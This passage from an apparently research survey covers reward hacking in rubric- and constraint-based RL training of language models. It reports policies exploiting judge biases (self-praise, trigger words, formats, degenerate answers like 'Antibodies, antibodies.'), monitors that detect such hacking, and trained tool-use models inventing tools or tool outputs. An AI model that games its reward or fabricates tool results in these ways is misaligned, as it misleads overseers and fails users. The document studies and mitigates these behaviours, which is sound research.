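Overall quality declined less with the strong judge than with the weak one. The decline was less than half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science.

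### Adding a known bias to the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to say when hacking began or which of the judge's weaknesses caused it. Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they know both. They add a bias of their own to the judge's score:

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b.$$

J_clean is an ordinary judge's score from 0 to 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a particular feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main runs, α is 0.5. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the biased score while the team monitors J_clean.

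Their instruction-following runs use VerInstruct, the training data from Peng and colleagues' VerIF. Each run tested one of four reward biases: for particular words such as "empower" (lexical bias), for a three-part structure (format bias), for self-praise, or for blessing phrases (tone bias). The policy learned to exploit the first three but did not exploit the tone bias during its run, perhaps because blessing phrases are rare in answers to these prompts.

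The onset of hacking is the first step at which two conditions hold:

- The average gap between the biased and clean scores has passed a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
- The feature appears in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the answers with near-perfect biased scores.

Wang and colleagues smoothed both curves over five steps and tried all 12 combinations of thresholds. They took the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest as its range.

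| Bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio in the last column offers an explanation for the timing. It compares how common the feature is in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{p_{\text{good}}/(1-p_{\text{good}})}{p_{\text{poor}}/(1-p_{\text{poor}})}.$$

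p_good is the share of good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) that have the feature, and p_poor is the share of poor answers that do. For self-praise, the ratio of 0.53 means that if 10% of poor answers praised themselves, only about 6% of good ones did. Early training makes good answers more common, which pushes self-praise down even though it earns a bonus. Words like "empower" were slightly more common in good answers, so training on quality spread them too, and the policy soon had many examples from which to learn that these words raised the reward.

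Runs on HealthBench show the same order, with self-praise again far behind the other biases at step 460. But the explanation is based on six runs, and the odds ratios are noisy. For example, the ratio for format bias was 0.86 over 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30.

How fast hacking spreads once it starts seems to depend on how easily the model can produce the rewarded feature. When asked to write in the rewarded format, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Format bias also spread the most slowly.

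Hacking did real damage to instruction following, which the team measured with strict IFBench scores:

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard (general chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The policy trained to praise itself scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench than the one trained without the added bias, a difference of about 29 prompts, and 8 points lower than the starting model. The same policy had the highest score on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark where a judge compares pairs of answers, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the decline. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit.

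These runs don't show how often hacking happens with ordinary judges. The bonus is worth half of the highest possible clean score, probably much more than most natural biases would add. A smaller bonus delays hacking. On HealthBench, the policy began to exploit lexical bias at step 133 when α was 0.3, at step 91 when it was 0.5, and at step 70 when it was 1. A weak natural bias might therefore go unnoticed in a short run and lead to hacking in a longer one.

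### Detecting the separation without a reference reward

Calling three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy. They put the rubric C_i for prompt x_i in the policy's system prompt and sample K = 10 answers. They then measure how likely the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

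$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\big[\ell(y_{ij}\mid x_i)-\ell(y_{ij}\mid x_i,C_i)\big],\qquad y_{ij}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i,C_i).$$

D is the set of 300 test prompts, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the policy assigns these answers a higher probability when it is given the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric.

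This works because the policy can already follow a rubric when it is shown one. Before training, it earned a medical reference reward of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The reward with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge, so the answers written with the rubric are a fairly stable target.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the reference reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak, while the training reward peaked near the end. A developer could stop the run when the gap stops closing, without consulting the panel. But the benefit may be small. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the best training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81% of reference reward, and stopping at the best gap lost at most 0.13%.

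The gap doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The gap may also be less useful for instruction following, where many criteria restate constraints already in the prompt, so adding the rubric might change the policy's answers very little.

Wang and colleagues instead use a language-model agent to read training logs. For each step, the logs include the prompts, answers, rubrics and biased scores, but not the clean scores or the added bias. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

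On the three instruction-following runs, the better version of the agent put the onset of hacking at steps 482, 132 and 383, compared with reference onsets of 478, 116 and 301. All three estimates fall within the reference ranges. It detected hacking in all six hacked runs, including those on HealthBench, with a total error of 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run. A general coding agent using the same language model had a total error of 198 steps. Simpler monitors, which looked at a fixed sample of steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

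The agent cost about five cents per run, but its task was easier than catching hacking live. It read the logs of finished runs, so it could work backwards from late answers in which the habit was obvious. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. In the HealthBench run that rewarded friendly closing phrases, the agent placed the onset of hacking to within seven steps but misidentified the habit as padding answers with commentary about them.

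## Instruction following when the reward is for something else

Many training runs use a reward that doesn't check whether an answer meets the user's constraints. A preference model scores the general impression an answer makes, and a mathematics reward checks only the final result. Instruction-following accuracy can still change during such training. Early preference training improved it, while training on reasoning has had effects ranging from a small gain to a clear loss.

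### How an unrelated reward can change accuracy

If the training prompts contain constraints, the effect depends on whether answers that meet them also tend to earn more reward. Let v(y) be 1 if answer y meets the constraints and 0 otherwise. For the optimal policy π* under a KL penalty, whose formula appeared in the section on why rewards stop tracking the intended behaviour,

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[v(y)\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big(v(y),\,r(y)\big).$$

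Weakening the penalty (raising 1/β) increases constraint satisfaction if the covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative. Suppose a user asks for a solution to a math problem in at most 100 words, and half of the reference policy's answers obey the limit. If 40% of the short answers and 60% of the long ones are correct, only 40% of the correct answers obey the limit. A policy that learns to give only correct answers, and otherwise stays close to the reference policy, will therefore break the limit about 60% of the time, up from 50%.

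Most mathematics training prompts contain no such limits, so the formula does not apply to them. Any change in instruction-following accuracy then comes from general habits, such as writing at length, that the policy carries over to other prompts.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early assistant model. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI trained a preference model to predict these rankings and used PPO to train the policy on the preference model's scores. The reward had no separate term for constraints, but contractors could rank an answer lower for ignoring one.

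Contractors evaluating the models also answered yes/no questions about each output, including whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3.

This comparison measures the combined effect of the imitation stage and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the reward contributed. Part of the gain may also have come from InstructGPT attempting tasks that GPT-3 didn't. For example, when a prompt asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote a story. InstructGPT still did worse when an instruction contained several constraints or one difficult constraint, such as summarizing a text in a set number of sentences.

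### Length bias

Preference models tend to score long answers higher, which can work against a limit such as "no more than 40 words". In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. They sorted answers into 20-token length bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. Any remaining gain came from a shift to longer answers.

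| Dataset | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is based on few comparable answers, because answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers shorter, the share was 15.1%.

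The team then replaced the preference model with a reward for length alone,

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

where L is a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. The figures for the learned preference models were 58%, 58% and 63%.

Human preferences explain only part of this bias. In WebGPT's data, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but the preference model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the preference models learned little from most examples and made their most confident predictions, both right and wrong, when length favored one answer.

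They did not test whether policies obeyed length limits. But a policy whose typical answer has more than doubled in length will probably exceed a maximum length more often, unless it has also learned to treat prompts with limits differently. The same bias toward longer answers could help it meet a minimum length.

Newer preference models still show some of this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, although longer answers may sometimes deserve higher scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers biases related to exclamation marks and the number of paragraphs. These biases could conflict with formatting constraints in the same way.

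### Whether preference models notice broken constraints

Training with a preference model could still improve constraint following if the model gave lower scores to answers that break constraints. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether preference models do this, using 160 prompts, each with a constraint like those in IFBench. For each prompt, the preference model scores four answers, only one of which meets the constraint. The team checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made that answer worse in other ways.

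Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the 15 leading preference models, picked the right answer 66.3% of the time. The other 14 scored between 35.0% and 50.6%, and random guessing would score 25%. The same Skywork model reached 98.4% on a test where the three wrong answers were off topic, so it was far better at recognising relevance than at checking a precise constraint.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 842 instructions, including conversations and system prompts. All the answers to an instruction come from the same model, which limits differences in style. An answer counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. The score is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

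People reached a correlation of 0.755, and Gemini 3 Pro, used as a judge, reached 0.609. No dedicated reward model exceeded 0.2. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means that the model orders 60% of pairs correctly. In the other 40%, a policy trained on its scores would get more reward for the answer that breaks more constraints. This may help explain why, in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments, training with a Skywork preference model raised scores on InFoBench but lowered them on FollowBench.

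### Training on mathematics

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, which adds one to three constraints, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas, to each of 420 mathematics problems. Code checks whether the response meets them. The main score is prompt-level accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether the model solves the problem.

The team trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in three ways. Some models imitated 18,000 correct long-reasoning solutions from QwQ-32B. Some did this and then had reinforcement learning, using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Others had only the reinforcement learning.

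| Starting model | Score | Before | Imitation | Imitation, then RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Constraints | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 |
| | Mathematics | 1.21 | 4.20 | 12.54 | 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Constraints | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 |
| | Mathematics | 13.59 | 23.10 | 32.82 | 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Constraints | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 |
| | Mathematics | 18.91 | 14.39 | 24.71 | 24.88 |
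| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Constraints | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 |
| | Mathematics | 20.68 | 29.11 | 40.65 | 32.61 |

Constraint scores fell in all 12 cases, while mathematics scores rose in 11. Most of the falls were small, though. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-7B's constraint score fell by 23 of the 420 prompts, but the other three models' scores fell by only two, four and eight.

Imitation damaged instruction following more than reinforcement learning did. It halved Qwen2.5-7B's constraint score, and subsequent reinforcement learning lowered the score by only one more prompt. In the other three models, reinforcement learning after imitation changed the constraint score by at most three prompts, even though it raised mathematics scores by 8 to 12 points. However, the constraint scores may have been too low to fall much further, because a model can meet an easy constraint, such as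 a limit of 500 words, by accident.

Fu and colleagues also tested the effect of length. They continued training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and varied the maximum length of its rollouts. Answers over the limit were cut off and earned no reward.

| Maximum rollout length (tokens) | Constraints | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 36.13 |
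| about 1,000 | 19.05 | 28.73 |
| about 2,000 | 16.43 | 36.32 |
| about 4,000 | 16.91 | 40.03 |
| about 8,000 | 14.29 | 39.82 |

The shortest length limit improved constraint following but reduced mathematics performance. Raising the limit from 4,000 tokens to the longest setting didn't improve mathematics performance, and the model met all the constraints on 11 fewer prompts. The decline in constraint following isn't perfectly steady, but the team changed only the length limit, so the results suggest that long reasoning contributes to it.

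A long chain of reasoning puts many tokens between the constraint and the final answer, which could make the constraint easier to miss. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's constraint score from 43.81 to 59.29 but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.00 to 63.81. The higher constraint score supports the idea that distance matters, but it could also come from the emphasis that a second mention adds.

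### A tool-use run with a smaller loss

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and then call software tools. The model's reward on validation tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while its accuracy fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench. Lambert and colleagues' largest Tülu 3 model gained a point on IFEval after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

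Several differences could explain why Fu and colleagues found a larger loss for Qwen2.5-7B:

- **Benchmark.** MathIF puts constraints on the same kind of problem that the policy practised without them, so habits from training are likely to reappear. IFEval's everyday requests look little like tool-use tasks.
- **Starting model.** Yin and colleagues started from an assistant that had already learned to follow instructions. Fu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B appears to be a base model, whose weaker ability may be easier to disrupt.
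- **Prompt format.** The tool-use policy had to put its reasoning in a marked block. When Fu and colleagues added a small reward for similar markers, Qwen2.5-7B's constraint score fell only to 14.52 instead of 10.48, but its mathematics score was also lower, at 24.80 instead of 28.39.
- **Answer length.** The mathematics runs encouraged long solutions. Tool-use tasks may need less reasoning before each action, but neither experiment controlled for length across the two kinds of task.

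The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. Testing both policies on both benchmarks would at least separate the effect of the benchmark from the effect of training.

A model's IFEval score can also stay stable while the model gets worse at things IFEval doesn't test, such as respecting the limits of its available tools. Yin and colleagues tested the tool-use policy on questions that required a tool it didn't have. With no tools available, the share of answers in which it made up a tool or its output rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. With only an irrelevant tool available, the share in which it misused that tool or made up another rose from 54.7% to 100%.

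In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) list weaker instruction following among the drawbacks of RLVR, but say these drawbacks are neither inevitable nor unique to it. The experiments here support that more cautious view, since imitation also lowered constraint scores and some reinforcement learning runs barely changed them.

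### Reasoning before an answer

A model trained to reason may follow instructions less well because training changed its weights, or because it now writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (*When Thinking Fails*, 2025) isolated the second effect by testing the same models with and without a prompt to think step by step, with no training between the two tests.

The prompt lowered IFEval accuracy in 13 of 14 models and ComplexBench scores in all of them. These are some of the IFEval results, measured as loose constraint-level accuracy:

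| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 53.0 | 56.4 |

Reasoning alone can therefore lower accuracy by as much as some training runs do. To measure the effect of training itself, researchers would need to test a policy with the same amount of reasoning before and after training.

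The stronger models in the table lost very little. DeepSeek-R1, which has had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning, also scored only slightly below DeepSeek-V3, with 83.3 against 85.2 on IFEval and 71.1 against 71.2 on ComplexBench. Their training differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning rewards.

Li and colleagues read the answers whose scores changed. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with precise wording, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and violated a simple limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

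They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Models gave less attention to the constraint while writing an answer if they had reasoned first. This fits the idea that long reasoning distracts models from constraints. But attention weights add up to 1, so extra text of any kind would probably take some attention away from the constraint.

Reasoning about the constraints themselves can help. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reviewed its reasoning and draft answer before finishing, its IFEval accuracy rose from 57.7 to 74.3, compared with 63.6 without reasoning. But the same method lowered ComplexBench scores for most models. Reasoning may help more when the reward checks the constraints, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' base-model runs, than when it checks only whether the mathematics is correct, because training can then favor reasoning that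 keeps track of the constraints.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users sometimes want to control a model's reasoning as well as its answer, for example by asking it to reason in their own language or in fewer words. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions, which applied to the reasoning text in one test and to the visible response in the other.

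On average, the six models followed the instruction in 57.3% of responses but 15.6% of reasoning texts. The best model for reasoning texts, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, followed it in 78.7% of responses and 25.0% of reasoning texts. All six scored zero when the reasoning had to be in JSON or in capital letters, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of instructions, and newer models may do better.

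IFEval normally checks only the final answer, so a model can score well on it while ignoring instructions about its reasoning. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because developers reward correct answers during training and pay little attention to the reasoning text. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples whose reasoning they had edited to follow the instructions. Adherence in the reasoning rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, adherence reached 44%, but accuracy fell to 68%.

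### Restoring instruction following in reasoning models

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, improved instruction following in reasoning models by putting constraints back into the reward, without using a stronger model as a judge. They added constraints one at a time, up to five, to each of about 3,000 requests, so that the policy could train on easier versions of each prompt.

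The team used code to check the constraints that code can test, and trained a small classifier on the model's own answers to check the others. If the team adds "keep it friendly" to the vaccine prompt, the model's answer to the new prompt becomes a positive example and its answer to the original prompt becomes a negative one. Some labels will be wrong, since the model can write a friendly answer without being asked, but the labels agreed closely with human judgments when the team checked them.

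The reward is the average score across the constraints. A constraint that code can check scores 0 or 1, and for any other constraint the score is the classifier's estimated probability that it was met. The training data also included 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, with a reward for correct answers.

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the results were:

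| Benchmark | Before | After | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (loose, by prompt) | 61.7 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| FollowBench (HSR) | 41.7 | 49.1 | 55.1 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Average of six reasoning and knowledge tests | 52.0 | 52.0 | 32.8 |

The model closed most of its gap with the ordinary assistant on IFEval and about half of it on the other two instruction-following benchmarks. Its average on the reasoning and knowledge tests didn't change, although its scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell slightly, from 51.2 to 49.9 and from 38.7 to 36.0.

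Adding constraints gradually accounts for part of the improvement. Without it, IFEval accuracy reached only 67.7. Using the classifier for every constraint, including those that code can check, gave 67.5. The classifier takes 0.3 seconds to score a group of answers, compared with 35.7 seconds for QwQ-32B, but its rankings agreed less well with human rankings (a Kendall correlation of 0.61 against 0.73).

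## Ways to keep reward and instruction following together

A policy trained only on constraint checks can raise its reward by neglecting the request. Researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting how far the policy moves, adding a measure of answer quality to the reward, or making rubrics harder to exploit. All the remedies tested on constraint training reduce the gain in constraint satisfaction, and several need a second model during training.

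### A stronger KL penalty

Raising β is the remedy that takes the least extra work, because most training setups already compute the KL penalty. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary IF-RLVR at seven values of β between 0 and 0.05. At their usual value of 0.001, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 22.22 to 41.44 and response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. At 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only 0.78 points to 23.00, a gain of about two of the benchmark's 300 prompts.

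Guo and colleagues found that hacking stayed common even with a KL penalty, unless the reward also checked whether the answer served the request. Their KL setting was 0.005, a tenth of the value that restored quality for Qwen3-1.7B, which may partly explain the apparent conflict with the first result. A weak penalty still lets the policy gain reward from shortcuts, while a strong one prevents most learning, including the useful part. The two teams also measured different things, and average quality can improve somewhat while a policy still takes shortcuts on many prompts designed to provoke them.

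The strong penalty probably worked by slowing the policy's change during training. Even β = 0.05 is weak in theory, since the optimal policy for a prompt with one constraint multiplies the odds of a passing answer by exp(20), or about 500 million. The optimal policies for 0.05 and 0.001 would therefore be nearly the same on such prompts, yet the trained policies were very different. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a KL penalty acted much like ending training early when they trained against preference models.

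### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training when other abilities start to decline, an approach that Guo and colleagues credit to the Tülu 3 team. The training reward doesn't show when to stop. In the run that Goldstein and colleagues tracked on constraint checks alone, answers had already become drastically shorter by the time the reward levelled off.

Periodic tests with a stronger judge can identify a better point to stop training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to separate test questions. The medical score peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. The science score peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% over the same steps. Stopping at the peak would have given a score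 about 3 points above the later average in medicine and 17 points above it in science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so the team could afford it only for periodic tests.

Early stopping suits these runs because quality rose and then fell. When a model is trained on constraint checks, quality may fall while constraint satisfaction is still rising. In that case, stopping early limits the loss of quality only by giving up further gains in constraint satisfaction.

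### A bonus from a preference model

Pyatkin and colleagues kept the constraint checks and added a preference model's opinion of the whole answer. If V is the reward from the checks and S is the preference model's score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7,\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the preference model's average score. Even a well-written answer gets no bonus if it fails every check. If V is the share of constraints met, the answer "Antibodies, antibodies." would probably earn 0.5, and a good explanation without the keyword would earn 1.5.

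The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with this reward for 1,100 steps:

| Benchmark | Before | Constraint checks only | With the preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The model avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The preference model may not explain the whole difference, because a typical run on checks alone lasted 2,000 steps and sampled 16 rollouts per prompt instead of 8.

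The formula can also penalize a poor answer for meeting a constraint. If V is again the share of constraints met, a poor answer that meets one of three earns 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17, less than an equally poor answer that meets none. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, so if all the answers to a prompt that pass at least one check score above 7, or all score below it, their preference scores don't help distinguish them.

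### IntentCheck

Guo and colleagues made serving the request a condition for any reward at all. Their IntentCheck has a judge work out what the user wants and decide whether the answer provides it. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=T(x,y)\wedge H(x,y),$$

where T is 1 if the answer fulfils the user's intent and H is 1 if it passes every script and every judged criterion. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the reward is 1 only if both are 1. An answer that copies a placeholder instead of writing a title earns nothing, even if the script accepts it.

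The team reports that IntentCheck cut the hack rate on trap prompts from 14.53% to 7.60%. The first figure is far below the peak of about 66% for training on scripts alone, so it must come from a different configuration or checkpoint. The check also reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gain on IFEval from 17 points to about 11. Some of the lost points may have come from answers that passed the scripts but weren't useful.

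The trained model's score on WildBench, which tests more realistic requests, also rose from 18.32 to 30.72. This gain is encouraging because trip wires detect only the shortcuts that someone anticipated. But the baseline is the model before training, so the gain may come from parts of the method other than the trip wires.

IntentCheck needs a judge throughout training, so the team used eight GPUs to run the judges in addition to the eight that trained the 7-billion-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced hacking almost as well as the usual 32-billion-parameter one, and IFEval accuracy still reached 81.89. However, the policy's average on 12 general benchmarks fell from 66.95 to 64.70 with the smaller judge, but rose slightly with the larger one.

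### CALIF: using the original model as a guide

Yoon and colleagues wanted to protect quality without adding a judge. Their Bayesian analysis, described earlier, shows that a constraint check ignores how plausible an answer is as a response to the request alone. They measure this with the reference policy's average log-likelihood per token,

$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

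Here x is the request without its constraints. The KL penalty, by contrast, compares the two models on the full prompt.

The team tried adding this likelihood to the reward as a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ) for answers that met at least one constraint. In this experiment, described earlier, answers grew longer and worse. A phrase becomes very predictable once it has appeared several times, so the policy earned the bonus by repeating itself. Only 17.7% of the two-token sequences in its answers were unique, compared with 71.3% before training.

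CALIF therefore rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a range. Before training starts, the reference policy writes two answers for each training prompt:

- y₀ answers the request with its constraints.
- y₁ answers the request alone.

The team scores both as responses to the request alone, which gives ℓ₀ = ℓ(y₀; x) and ℓ₁ = ℓ(y₁; x). The lower bound, ℓ₀, shows how well the original model kept to the request while handling the constraints. An answer that scores below it may neglect the request more than the original model's answer did. The upper bound, ℓ₁, is the likelihood of a natural answer without constraints. There is little reason for a constrained answer to be more predictable than that, so a higher value may indicate repetition.

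With v as the share of constraints met and α as the size of the bonus, the reward when ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ₁ is

$$r(x,c,y)=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0,\\ v+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1.\end{cases}$$

If the two reference answers are in the opposite order, CALIF gives no bonus. It rewards v up to ℓ₁ and nothing above it.

The lower bound adapts to awkward constraints, as long as the reference policy follows them. If a prompt requires an emoji after every sentence and y₀ includes them, ℓ₀ will be fairly low, and other answers with emojis can still get the bonus. If the reference policy ignores the constraint, ℓ₀ will be close to ℓ₁, and an answer that follows it may miss the bonus because it looks unusual. This could be one reason CALIF teaches fewer constraints than ordinary IF-RLVR.

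#### Results and ablations

Across five model configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 34.64, while average quality changed little, from 4.51 to 4.59. Ordinary IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction to 44.93, so CALIF achieved about 43% of that gain. On prompts that the models passed both before and after training, quality rose by 0.01 points under CALIF and fell by 1.26 under IF-RLVR. On the earlier prompt about four musical forms, the CALIF policy defined all four instead of only naming them.

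Models trained with CALIF also beat their starting points in 40 of 45 comparisons on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, compared with 14 for models trained with IF-RLVR. CALIF beat IF-RLVR in 41 of the 45. All four exceptions were on ComplexBench's format constraints, which most resemble the training data.

The ablations on Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound does:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
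|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Without the lower bound, even the least plausible answers get the bonus, while very predictable ones still lose everything. The result is as bad as IF-RLVR, and the answers are even shorter. Without the upper bound, answers grow longer and more predictable, and quality falls by about half a point.

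Each bound normally comes from a single sampled answer, which could make the range unreliable, so the team estimated narrower and wider ranges from eight samples of each kind. Constraint satisfaction was 28.67 with the narrower range and 30.67 with the wider one, and quality stayed at 4.0 with both.

CALIF also preserved quality when the team varied the bonus α from 0.001 to 1. GRPO's scaling probably helps explain why a bonus as small as 0.001 can work. Suppose every rollout in a group meets all its constraints, but only half fall within the likelihood range. With α = 0.1, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages are practically the same with α = 0.001.

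The method adds little computation. The team generates the reference answers once, and each rollout then needs at most one extra pass through a model that the KL penalty already uses. But likelihood doesn't directly measure truth, so a fluent answer with a false claim can earn the bonus. CALIF also relies on the original model giving good answers to the request, and a better answer can lose its whole reward if it is more predictable than those answers.

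### The same three answers under each reward

The three vaccine answers from the first section show how differently these rewards work. This example assumes that the preference model and the intent judge accept both explanations but not "Antibodies, antibodies.", and that only the explanations fall within CALIF's range. The table gives each answer's advantage in a group of three:

| Reward | Full explanation | Explanation without the keyword | "Antibodies, antibodies." |
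|---|---|---|---|
| Share of constraints met | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| With the preference model | +1.07 | +0.27 | −1.34 |
| IntentCheck | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| CALIF | +0.93 | −1.39 | +0.46 |

Only the preference-model reward reinforces the good explanation that lacks the keyword, which may help explain why models trained with it learn to follow fewer constraints. IntentCheck discourages that explanation and the two-word answer equally. CALIF reinforces the two-word answer in this group, but less than the full explanation. CALIF's bonus matters most once every rollout meets the same number of constraints, when the two-word answer would get a negative advantage.

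### CALIF compared with a judge

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood test with a judge, using a simpler version of the preference-model bonus. An answer earned an extra 0.1 if it met at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average. They tried the starting model as its own judge, then the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Policy | Source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
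|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| | The starting model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 |
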